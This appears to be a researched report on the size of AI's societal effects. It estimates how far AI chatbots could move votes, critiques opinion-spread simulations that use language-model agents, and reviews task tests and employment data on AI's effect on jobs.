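Kalla and Broockman attribute these results to party loyalty. By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have heard most of the arguments they care to remember, and most of them choose by party label. On ballot measures, which have no party label, campaigns gained about 3 points on average. Inattention is not a good explanation, because canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's own studies spoke to voters face to face. The other side's replies didn't cancel the effect either, since a rival campaign doesn't know which households the researchers picked and so can't reply only to those.

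Advertising experiments have had similar results. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people, in 59 experiments run week by week, to see whether small average effects concealed large ones in particular circumstances. The effects were small regardless of who paid for the advert, what it said or who watched it. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured the effect of digital adverts on actual votes, comparing Democratic vote share across precincts in a randomised trial, and again found a small effect.

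AI might be more persuasive than the people in these studies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI models moved opinion on British policy issues 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues. But the paper attributes this advantage to how much information AI can supply. After coaching, the debaters matched a model that had to write at human speed and length. If Kalla and Broockman are right that voters near a general election have already absorbed the arguments they want, extra information should no longer persuade them. Settling this would take a field experiment on candidate choice close to an election, because surveys on policy issues can't show whether AI changes votes at that stage.

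### Why surveys overstate the effect

Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to pay attention, usually for money. They see one side's case without the replies, news and conversations that would surround it in a campaign, and researchers often ask for their opinion minutes later. Participants may also be unusually willing to engage. Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through a paid survey site were more persuadable or more engaged in their chats than people who arrived through adverts on Meta's platforms.

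The *Nature* experiments could instead understate the effect of AI persuasion. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and this may have put some of them on their guard.

To estimate the overall discount, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advert's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube, where viewers can't skip it but needn't watch closely. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. These are guesses, but they come from people who know the field.

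### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues treat persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and most AI experiments skip the first step. They measured the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot by buying adverts on Meta's platforms, with and without an offer of $1 for taking part. They also priced recruitment through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants, and compared these costs with the cost of adverts on YouTube.

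| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the third column. Both methods had a lasting effect of about 5 points in the survey, but Chen and colleagues counted only 1% of the advert's effect, the lowest figure any expert gave, and all of the chatbot's. They acknowledge that this could make the chatbot look better than it is. At the experts' median of 14%, an advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot would be cheaper only if adverts kept less than about 2% of their survey effect while the chatbot kept all of its own.

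If both kept the same share, adverts would be 48 to 74 times cheaper. That probably overstates their advantage, since someone who chooses to reply to a chatbot is paying attention in a way that a YouTube viewer may not be. The calculation also counts anyone who changed their view on a policy as a "persuaded voter", and assumes without evidence that this change is equivalent to a vote.

Models have improved since. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that conversations with newer models raised support for the tuition policy by 20 points, compared with 14 for a campaign advert. For the minimum wage, the figures were 14 and 6. The researchers measured these effects only immediately afterwards. Even if the whole advantage lasted, a conversation would be worth about two adverts but still cost around 50 times as much.

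Reaching enough people is a separate problem. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages in a conversation. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and, under the researchers' generous assumptions, about 57,000 votes nationwide.

### AI texting in the 2026 elections

Campaigns have since tried this on real voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text people it had identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The assistant offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that it messaged more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks.

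That is an engagement rate of about 1%, close to the rate in Chen and colleagues' Meta test. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, another firm said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, also about 1%. It also said that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, so between 0.5% and 2% of recipients have a long conversation.

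The one-in-ten engagement rate in the worked example therefore looks far too high for a campaign that has to approach voters itself. If 1% engaged, a campaign that texted every voter in the state would have 50,000 conversations, a fifth of the number in the example.

Taylor won by a large margin, but that isn't evidence that the assistant helped. If each of the 10,000 conversations had the effect in the example and none of it faded, they would have gained Taylor about 400 votes. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reported that a growing number of midterm campaigns were experimenting with AI texting by late October. The figures the firms have given are counts of messages and replies. To learn how many votes the conversations changed, a campaign would have to text a random part of its list and compare that group with the rest after the election, as Kalla and Broockman did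 with canvassing.

### Which input matters most

Halving any one input halves the estimate, so the inputs that matter most are the ones an assessor knows least about. Each row of the next table changes one input of the worked example and keeps the rest the same. The upper limit for conversations is the 10–15% of Americans who use chatbots to learn about elections, according to surveys cited in Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. The lower limit is the number of conversations in Wisconsin. The range for conversion comes from the made-up ratings above.

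| Input | Range | Votes gained (4,000 in the example) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who have a conversation | 0.2% to 15% | 160 to 12,000 |
| Effect on vote choice in an experiment | 4 to 10 points | 4,000 to 10,000 |
| Share of that effect that holds in real life | 1% to 60% | 40 to 2,400 |
| People who switch after a 4-point change in attitude | 2% to 8% | 2,000 to 8,000 |
| Persistence after a month | A third to a half | 3,300 to 5,000 |
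| Share that the other side cancels | All to none | 0 to 4,000 |

The number of conversations varies 75-fold and the discount for real life 60-fold, while the effect in an experiment varies only 2.5-fold. Setting the first two to their lowest values gives about two votes, and their highest values give 7,200. Yet developers and academics have mostly studied the effect in experiments. A count of real conversations or a single good field trial would narrow the estimate much more than another survey experiment.

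Counter-persuasion can cancel the gain, but only if the other side matches the effort. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots and equal budgets would each win some voters and leave the margin about where it was. A campaign with only human volunteers would struggle to win as many voters as one with chatbots. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of people who began opposed to the persuader's position came to support it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

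Hewitt (2024) found that testing adverts helps campaigns pick the persuasive ones, but that the benefit goes mainly to campaigns rich enough to show them widely. Chatbots are likely to favour richer campaigns in the same way while conversations remain expensive to start. If two opposing chatbots both give voters false information, voters are left with false beliefs even if the effects on the vote cancel out.

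### Chatbots that voters already use

Most of these limits come from having to interrupt people, so they don't apply when voters start the conversation themselves. A voter may also ask a chatbot again the day before the vote, and a rival campaign can't reply because it doesn't see the answer. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans ask chatbots for election information and that some answers recommend candidates.

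Suppose 12% of the 5 million voters consult a chatbot, and its answers give one candidate an advantage of half a point among them. If they keep consulting it until election day, so that the effect doesn't fade, the candidate gains 3,000 votes. That is three-quarters of the gain in the original example, though the effect is only an eighth as large.

A slant might also appear in conversations that are not about politics. The psychologist Jacob Teeny gave Science News the example of someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and learns that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. There is no evidence yet that such remarks change votes. If voters use different chatbots, slants in different directions would partly cancel out, but a slant shared by the leading models would not.

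Influence on votes is not always harmful. The Stanford researchers built an AI voter guide on nonpartisan data and tested it with 2,474 voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. People who used it chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than a comparison group did.

Everyday chatbots avoid the limits of reach and attention, but party loyalty still limits their effect on votes. Someone who has voted Republican for thirty years is unlikely to stop because of a chatbot's summary of the candidates. The risk is probably greatest in primaries, ballot measures and local races, where voters have no party label to rely on or know little about the candidates, and so have more reason to ask a chatbot. McQue also found mistakes about the voting process, which can affect elections without changing anyone's mind. For example, a loyal supporter who is given the wrong registration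 deadline can lose the chance to vote.

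## Simulating how AI influence spreads through a population

The election calculation includes only the people an AI model talks to. It leaves out later effects, such as when a persuaded voter argues with a relative who has never used a chatbot, or stops listening to friends who disagree. Researchers study these effects with simulations, in which a computer updates the opinions of many artificial people, called agents, as they interact. Simulations can include networks (who talks to whom) and feedback (people who have changed their minds go on to change others'). They can also reveal tipping points, where a small change in one condition leads to a very different outcome.

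### A rule for changing minds

The oldest simulations use rules simple enough to work through by hand. *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000) introduced one of the best known. Each agent has an opinion between 0 and 1, and at each step two random agents meet. If their opinions, *x* and *x′*, differ by less than a threshold *d*, each moves towards the other by a fraction *μ* of the gap, to *x* + *μ*(*x′* − *x*) and *x′* + *μ*(*x* − *x′*). Otherwise, neither opinion changes. Modellers call this bounded confidence, because agents are influenced only by opinions near their own.

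Suppose Ann's opinion is 0.2, Bob's is 0.4 and Cat's is 0.65. The threshold *d* is 0.3, and *μ* is 0.5, so two people who listen to each other meet halfway. If Ann meets Cat, neither changes, because the gap between them is 0.45, which is more than *d*. If Ann then meets Bob, both move to 0.3. Bob is now 0.35 from Cat, so the two can no longer influence each other. If Bob had met Cat first, both would have moved to 0.525, and neither could then have influenced Ann. With a threshold of 0.4, all three would eventually agree, whatever order they met in.

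In the model in Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues' *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, agents influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than a threshold, d. Opinions that start evenly spread settle into about 1/(2*d*) clusters, rounded down. A threshold above 0.3 gives one cluster, and a threshold of 0.2 gives two. But when eight of 200 agents (4%) had a threshold of 0.4 and the rest 0.2, the two clusters slowly merged, because those eight kept interacting with both. Adding up the effects on each individual would not have predicted this merger.

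### Adding an AI that never changes its mind

Under this rule, the two agents in each meeting move equally far in opposite directions, so conversation alone can't change a population's average opinion. An AI agent that always argues for the same position can change that average.

With the threshold back at 0.3, an AI agent added to the example at 0.9 moves Cat, who is 0.25 away, to 0.775. Cat is then too far from Bob for the two to influence each other, so the AI loses its only route to Bob. If *μ* were 0.1, Cat would move only to 0.675 and could still pull Bob upwards. As long as small steps like this keep everyone within range of someone else, the whole group ends up at 0.9. An AI that moves people less in each interaction can therefore have more influence in the end.

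Published models differ on how agents who hold firmly to their opinions affect a population. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that in models of human opinion, a committed minority typically pulls the population towards its own position. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) reports that in some bounded-confidence models, extremists who listen to almost nobody keep opinions fluctuating indefinitely. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models AI altering the opinions people express when they use it to write. The long-run average opinion shifted towards the AI's bias, by an amount that depended on assumptions about who uses AI and how stubborn people are.

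A short calculation shows how much such assumptions matter. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents give a weight *s*, their susceptibility, to what others think and 1 − *s* to their own initial opinion. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, everyone hears from everyone else, and one account in ten is an AI fixed at 1. In the first round, people move by less than 0.05. But they then hear from others who have also moved, and the average person's opinion *x* keeps rising until

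*x* = *s*(0.1 × 1 + 0.9*x*) + (1 − *s*) × 0.5

With *s* = 0.823, people settle at 0.66. With *s* = 0.979, they settle at 0.91, so the total shift is more than twice as large. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) estimated both values of *s* for agents played by GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large, though the formula fitted Mistral's agents worst. In the first round, the two populations would differ by less than 0.01, which is too little for most experiments to detect.

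### Agents played by language models

Rule-based agents can't process text, so simulations that use them can't show which AI messages would persuade people. In newer simulations, a language model plays each agent. Researchers give it a profile, such as a person's age, job and politics, and tell it to respond as that person would. The program shows the agent posts or messages, records what it does, adds this to its memory and passes the results on to other agents.

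Such a simulation works only if the model responds roughly as the real person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,052 American adults. Each participant spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours and completed surveys, economic games and five experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each person using varying amounts of this information. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which shows how consistent their own answers are.

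| Measure | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from surveys and interview | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers that match the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between answers to different questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Typical size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

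Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, so a demographic profile added only about one percentage point. The interviews and surveys added another 12 points. They did not help with the economic games, where no simulation predicted people's choices better than the group average did.

Other tests of individual accuracy have had worse results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used a language model to build a "digital twin" of each participant from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the participants' in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share misinformation, the average correlation was only 0.20. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model given no personal information.

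Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, tested whether language models can predict how a person reacts to a post, the step that matters most for spread on social media. They had 1,511 Serbians react to 56 posts and asked agents built on 27 language models to predict the reactions. When the choice was between like and dislike, the agents scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A conventional text classifier scored 0.36, but it had the advantage of training on real reactions.

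### Predicting experiments

Mistakes about individuals matter less if they cancel out across a group. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. According to the version published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies.

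GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes that its estimates were around twice the real effects. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off Covid vaccines. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help a propagandist by ranking them.

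Predictions are also less reliable on some subjects that are central to political persuasion. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but worse results on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethics. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor. A simulation of spread needs those interactions because it has to predict who responds to whom.

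### Simulated platforms

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates X and Reddit with up to a million agents, which can post, repost, follow and comment. A recommendation system selects what they see. The researchers tested the simulation by recreating 198 real cases of posts spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. The simulated spread differed from the real spread by about 30% on a normalised measure of error. The number of people who took part matched well, but the chains of reposts were too short. This is a serious fault in a model of influence, because the reason to use a simulation instead of a simple calculation is to capture how ideas pass from person to person.

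The agents also followed the crowd more than people do. When a comment began with one dislike, agents tended to keep its score low, while people were more likely to vote it back up.

Yang and colleagues then ran a million agents for a week on 24 high-end processors and found that four false news stories generated more posts than four true ones. They had invented the false stories, so this result can't be compared with real spread. The agreement with Twitter on a few hundred users is weak evidence that a million agents behave realistically.

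*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) simulated the daily lives of more than 10,000 agents. When a simulated hurricane hit, agents stopped travelling and later resumed, much as people did during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. When agents received a basic income, they spent more and became less depressed, as in a real trial in Texas. The paper presents this agreement with real-world results as evidence that its system captures human behaviour, but these are weak tests because most people could have guessed the direction of both results.

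The simulation's result on persuasion is harder to believe. Agents discussed gun control, and one group received only messages that opposed their views. Everyone in that group shifted, with 89% becoming more moderate and 11% switching sides. Kalla and Broockman found that real campaigns near a general election change almost nobody's mind.

### How simulated people go wrong

Simulated populations have too little variety, which can change the predicted outcome. Suppose a real population has evenly spread opinions and a threshold of 0.2, so it splits into two clusters. When Park and colleagues simulated people from demographic profiles, the opinions had only 70% of the real spread. Narrowing the spread that much has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, which gives one cluster, so the simulation would wrongly predict consensus. With 87% of the real spread, as in the simulations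 from surveys and interviews, the equivalent threshold is 0.23 and the population still splits in two.

Language models also tend to make the people they simulate nicer than they really are. Bojić and colleagues cite research in which models were by default more agreeable, more conscientious and less manipulative than typical humans. Stanford (2025) reports that the researcher Anthis lists biased and sycophantic answers among the problems to solve, but is optimistic about solving them. A sycophantic agent will be too easy to persuade, and it may also lead the persuader to use more manipulative tactics, as simulated participants did in Google's tests.

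The choice of language model can affect the results more than the factors researchers meant to study. In earlier work by Chuang and colleagues, which *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) summarises, agents drifted towards accurate information and consensus, whatever their persona. In four of the eight models in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, however, agents came to agree confidently on false claims. A researcher studying whether AI misinformation would take hold could therefore get either answer, depending on the model. How the agents were connected explained almost none of the variation in final opinions, while the model's own bias and the wording of the prompts explained much more.

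The same study had up to 10% of agents refuse to change their minds. These stubborn agents moved the population's average opinion by at most 0.15, but they cut the share of runs that reached consensus from 100% to zero with Llama and from 91% to 10% with Mistral. If people behaved like the simulated agents, a persistent AI campaign would divide them more than it converted them. The usual models of human opinion predict the opposite, and only data on real people can settle which is right.

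Finally, a model's training data may include the outcomes it is tested on. OASIS used a language model released in 2024 to recreate Twitter rumours from about a decade ago. Memorisation can't explain GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments, so models do more than repeat their training data. But an assessor needs to predict the effects of AI campaigns that haven't happened yet, and reproducing a famous past event is weak evidence that a simulation can predict them.

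### Checking simulations of AI influence

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models as agents. The journal version is titled "Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation". Rule-based models were already hard to validate, because many different rules can produce the same overall pattern. Language models make validation harder, since nobody can write down the rule an agent is following. Convincing conversation between agents is only weak evidence that a simulation is valid, because an agent can produce realistic dialogue even when its opinions shift far too easily.

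Some simulations check their results against real data. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) bases its agents on survey records, weights them to match the population and compares its forecasts with the official index of consumer confidence. *SocioVerse2* (2026) compares its results with data that include observed opinion trends and official statistics, but cautions that claims about real-world causes need external validation.

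Simulations of AI influence are less developed. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) measures how much AI changes a group's opinions, but not in which direction, and presents its findings as hypotheses about human groups. Properly checking such a simulation would require data from a real community on how much AI influence each person received and how their opinions changed over time. A platform could collect this data by introducing an AI feature in randomly chosen communities before others.

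### Sound and unsound uses

Simulations are useful for comparing interventions. In AgentSociety, suspending accounts that repeatedly shared inflammatory messages limited the spread of those messages more than cutting the links along which they travelled. A platform could use that result to decide which measure to try first on real users. The comparison is more trustworthy than the estimate for either measure alone, because a fault in the simulation that affects both estimates equally will largely cancel out. A fault that affects one estimate more may not cancel out, so researchers should repeat the comparison with different models, prompts and networks, and rely on it only if the ranking holds.

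A comparison can also show which human experiments are worth running. Schroeder and colleagues worry that AI swarms will persuade people by seeming to be many independent voices. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage for messages from many sources over the same exposure from fewer sources. Its claims are limited to its own synthetic system, so the result doesn't refute the worry. But it suggests an experiment on people that varies the number of apparent sources while keeping the number of messages the same.

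Simulations are also good for finding the assumptions that most affect the result. In the calculation with 10% AI accounts, a modest change in susceptibility more than doubled the eventual shift. This gives an assessor reason to measure how firmly people hold to their initial opinions, which an ordinary experiment lasting several weeks can do. Rule-based models are often better for this, because they need little computing power to run thousands of times and the assessor can change one number while holding the rest fixed.

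No current simulation can reliably forecast the size of a real effect, such as how many votes an AI campaign would move. Scaling results down by a fixed factor to correct for exaggeration would not fix this, because the error varies too much. In one of Park and colleagues' five experiments, the real effect was a statistically insignificant 0.04 standard deviations. Agents built from demographics gave 0.23, and agents built from surveys gave −0.16, which has the wrong sign. Diffuse harms consist of effects about this small, and feedback between agents can multiply the error as easily as the effect.

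## Task tests as early signs of economic disruption

A developer can test whether its model can draft a contract or deal with a customer's complaint, but not how many paralegals or call-centre workers will lose work as a result, because that depends on what employers do next. They have to start using the model for the task, reorganise around it, and then hire or employ fewer people, or pay them less. Researchers have measures for each stage. The earliest measures give the most warning but are the weakest evidence about jobs.

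### Exposure scores

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up. Eloundou and colleagues introduced a widely used set of scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They took lists of tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. In one version of the score, called β, a task counts as 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 if neither would be enough. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which three count as 1, four as 0.5 and three as 0, gets a score of 0.5.

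The scores are judgements about what was technically possible in 2023, not results from running a model on the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues chose not to distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. A high score is therefore a reason to expect an occupation to change, but it doesn't indicate whether its workers will gain or lose.

### Tests on real work

Later tests give models actual work to do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts then compared a model's output with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The best models matched or beat the professional nearly half the time.

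Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents whole freelance projects and had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

Both scores are out of date. OpenAI reported 71% on GDPval for its GPT-5.2 model in December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. But the gap between the two tests is still informative, because models of the same generation scored nearly 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on the freelance projects. A GDPval task comes with a full brief, while a freelance project usually takes longer and has more parts that can go wrong. If a regulator had set a warning level at half of all tasks, models would have been close to it on GDPval but far below it on the freelance projects.

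METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks involve software. In 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A time horizon is easier to relate to a job than a percentage score, because employers pay for time. But the time saved also depends on how long the work takes to check. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on a task that takes a person eight hours, and an employee spends an hour checking each attempt and redoes the failures by hand. The average task then takes 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours of human work, a saving of 38%. If checking takes four hours, the employer saves no time. A model that succeeds 90% of the time saves 78% with one-hour checks and 40% with four-hour checks.

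### Data on use

Usage data show whether people have started giving the work to AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks, and separates conversations where the user hands over a task (automation) from those where the user works on it with Claude (complementary use). The March 2025 release covered only Anthropic's consumer app. Later releases, up to April 2026, also cover companies that build Claude into their own software.

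The index covers one company's customers, and a conversation about a task may not come from someone in that occupation. A question about a lease might come from a lawyer or from a tenant who would otherwise have hired one, and the effect on lawyers could be quite different in each case.

The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Genre and Parpais (2026) report in *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but mostly in a limited or experimental way. Only 31% of the firms using it had noticed a gain in productivity, or about 21% of all the firms. The most common obstacle to going further was a lack of uses for it, which 38% of firms mentioned.

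### Why a task score does not fix the outcome

Even if we know how much labour AI saves, the number of jobs could rise or fall. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), describes how AI can replace workers but can also increase demand for labour by raising productivity. The net effect is still uncertain.

Much depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%. If labour per unit and price are both fractions of their old levels, then

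labour needed = labour per unit × price^(−elasticity)

Suppose AI halves the labour needed to provide a service and the price falls by 40%. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, sales rise to 1.29 times their old level and the total labour needed falls by about 35% (0.5 × 1.29 ≈ 0.65). If the elasticity is 1.5, sales rise to 2.15 times their old level and the labour needed rises by about 8%. The labour needed stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.36, and testing the AI model cannot show whether a service is above or below that point.

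The table shows that the price cut matters as much as the elasticity. In every case, AI halves the labour per unit.

| Fall in price | Change in labour, elasticity 0.5 | Change in labour, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −35% | +8% |
| 20% | −44% | −30% |
| None | −50% | −50% |

The French firms don't expect their selling prices to fall significantly, according to Genre and Parpais. If the firms are right, extra sales will preserve few of their jobs. They still expect only a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, presumably because AI will save far less than half of their labour.

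When adoption is slow, national statistics understate the effect for a time. If only a fifth of local markets have reorganised around AI, a 35% fall in labour in those markets appears as a 7% fall nationally.

Most jobs include tasks that AI can't do. If AI halves the time spent on tasks that take up 60% of a job, the labour needed per unit of output falls by 30%. New work, such as checking what the AI produces, offsets some of this reduction. If that work takes a tenth of the original labour, the fall is 20% instead of 30%.

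### What has happened to young workers

The clearest signs of a change in employment come from young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by β score. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

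Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Firms were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but young workers already in those jobs were not leaving or losing them more often. Base pay had not adjusted in the same way.

Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and might have hurt the same occupations. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for interest rates, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of workers with a college degree cut the difference to 9 points. With controls for interest rates, education and remote work together, the difference was 8 points and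 no longer statistically significant.

The education result could mean that something other than AI is hurting young graduates, or that AI hurts them most because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. A statistical control can't separate these explanations. The researchers did find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence that a poor market for graduates doesn't explain the whole gap.

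The other main objection is about timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject AI as the explanation for an earlier version of the finding. Several studies, including theirs, show that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this, but reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, which seems right, because the evidence justifies close attention but can't establish how much of the gap is due to AI.

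### Why studies in other countries differ

Separating hiring from headcount resolves some of the disagreement between studies. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), examines permanent contracts in France. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. Departures also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively. Firms that used AI intensively showed no significant difference in total employment.

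For example, suppose 1,000 people work in an occupation, and each year 100 join and 100 leave. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, then 72 join and 77 leave. Headcount shrinks by only 0.5% a year, so a study of headcount would find almost no change. A study of hiring would find a large one, because people looking for a first job have more than a quarter fewer openings.

Canadian results fit this pattern in part. Mehdi and Frenette, in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more difficulty finding jobs, while workers in those occupations lost or left jobs about as often as others did. The Bank traces this change back to 2019, however, so generative AI can't have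 started it.

The choice of comparison group also matters. A November 2026 Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. TD Economics attributes Canada's weaker demand for labour more to the business cycle than to AI.

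A comparison group can instead make the loss look too large if AI affects that group too. Suppose exposed and unexposed jobs each employ 100 young workers, and AI pushes five workers from the exposed jobs into the unexposed ones. Exposed employment falls to 95 and unexposed employment rises to 105, so the gap is about 10%, twice the actual loss in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in how often workers switched between the groups, but graduates who choose unexposed jobs from the start would widen the gap in the same way.

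Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and compared chatbot users with non-users rather than comparing occupations. They found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. This is strong evidence that chatbots had changed little for those workers by 2024. It is weaker evidence about young people who never got a job, because everyone in the comparison already had one.

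The other Nordic results are mixed. In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, compared with an EU average of 15%, so an effect should appear there early. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers tried three methods and found no evidence that young workers were particularly vulnerable. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weak economy, but reports that young people find it increasingly hard to get jobs exposed to AI.

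Different exposure measures probably explain less. The French researchers had a language model score occupations, taking into account how much expertise, physical presence and human contact each task needs. This method could class some jobs differently from β. But the American gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues use other exposure measures.

### Call centres

Call centres are a useful case because chatbots can do their main task, and demand for it is probably inelastic. Few people will phone a helpline more often just because calls cost the company less. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work before ChatGPT, but it has since stalled or declined while other office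 work has kept growing.

Workers are harmed partly by losing chances to move into better jobs. Of those who change jobs, only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-centre employment is still growing fast, while others say the industry is shrinking. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company that moves work abroad adds jobs there while cutting them at home. An assessor who looked only at the Philippines or only at the United States would misjudge the industry's total employment.

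### Did any measure predict the changes?

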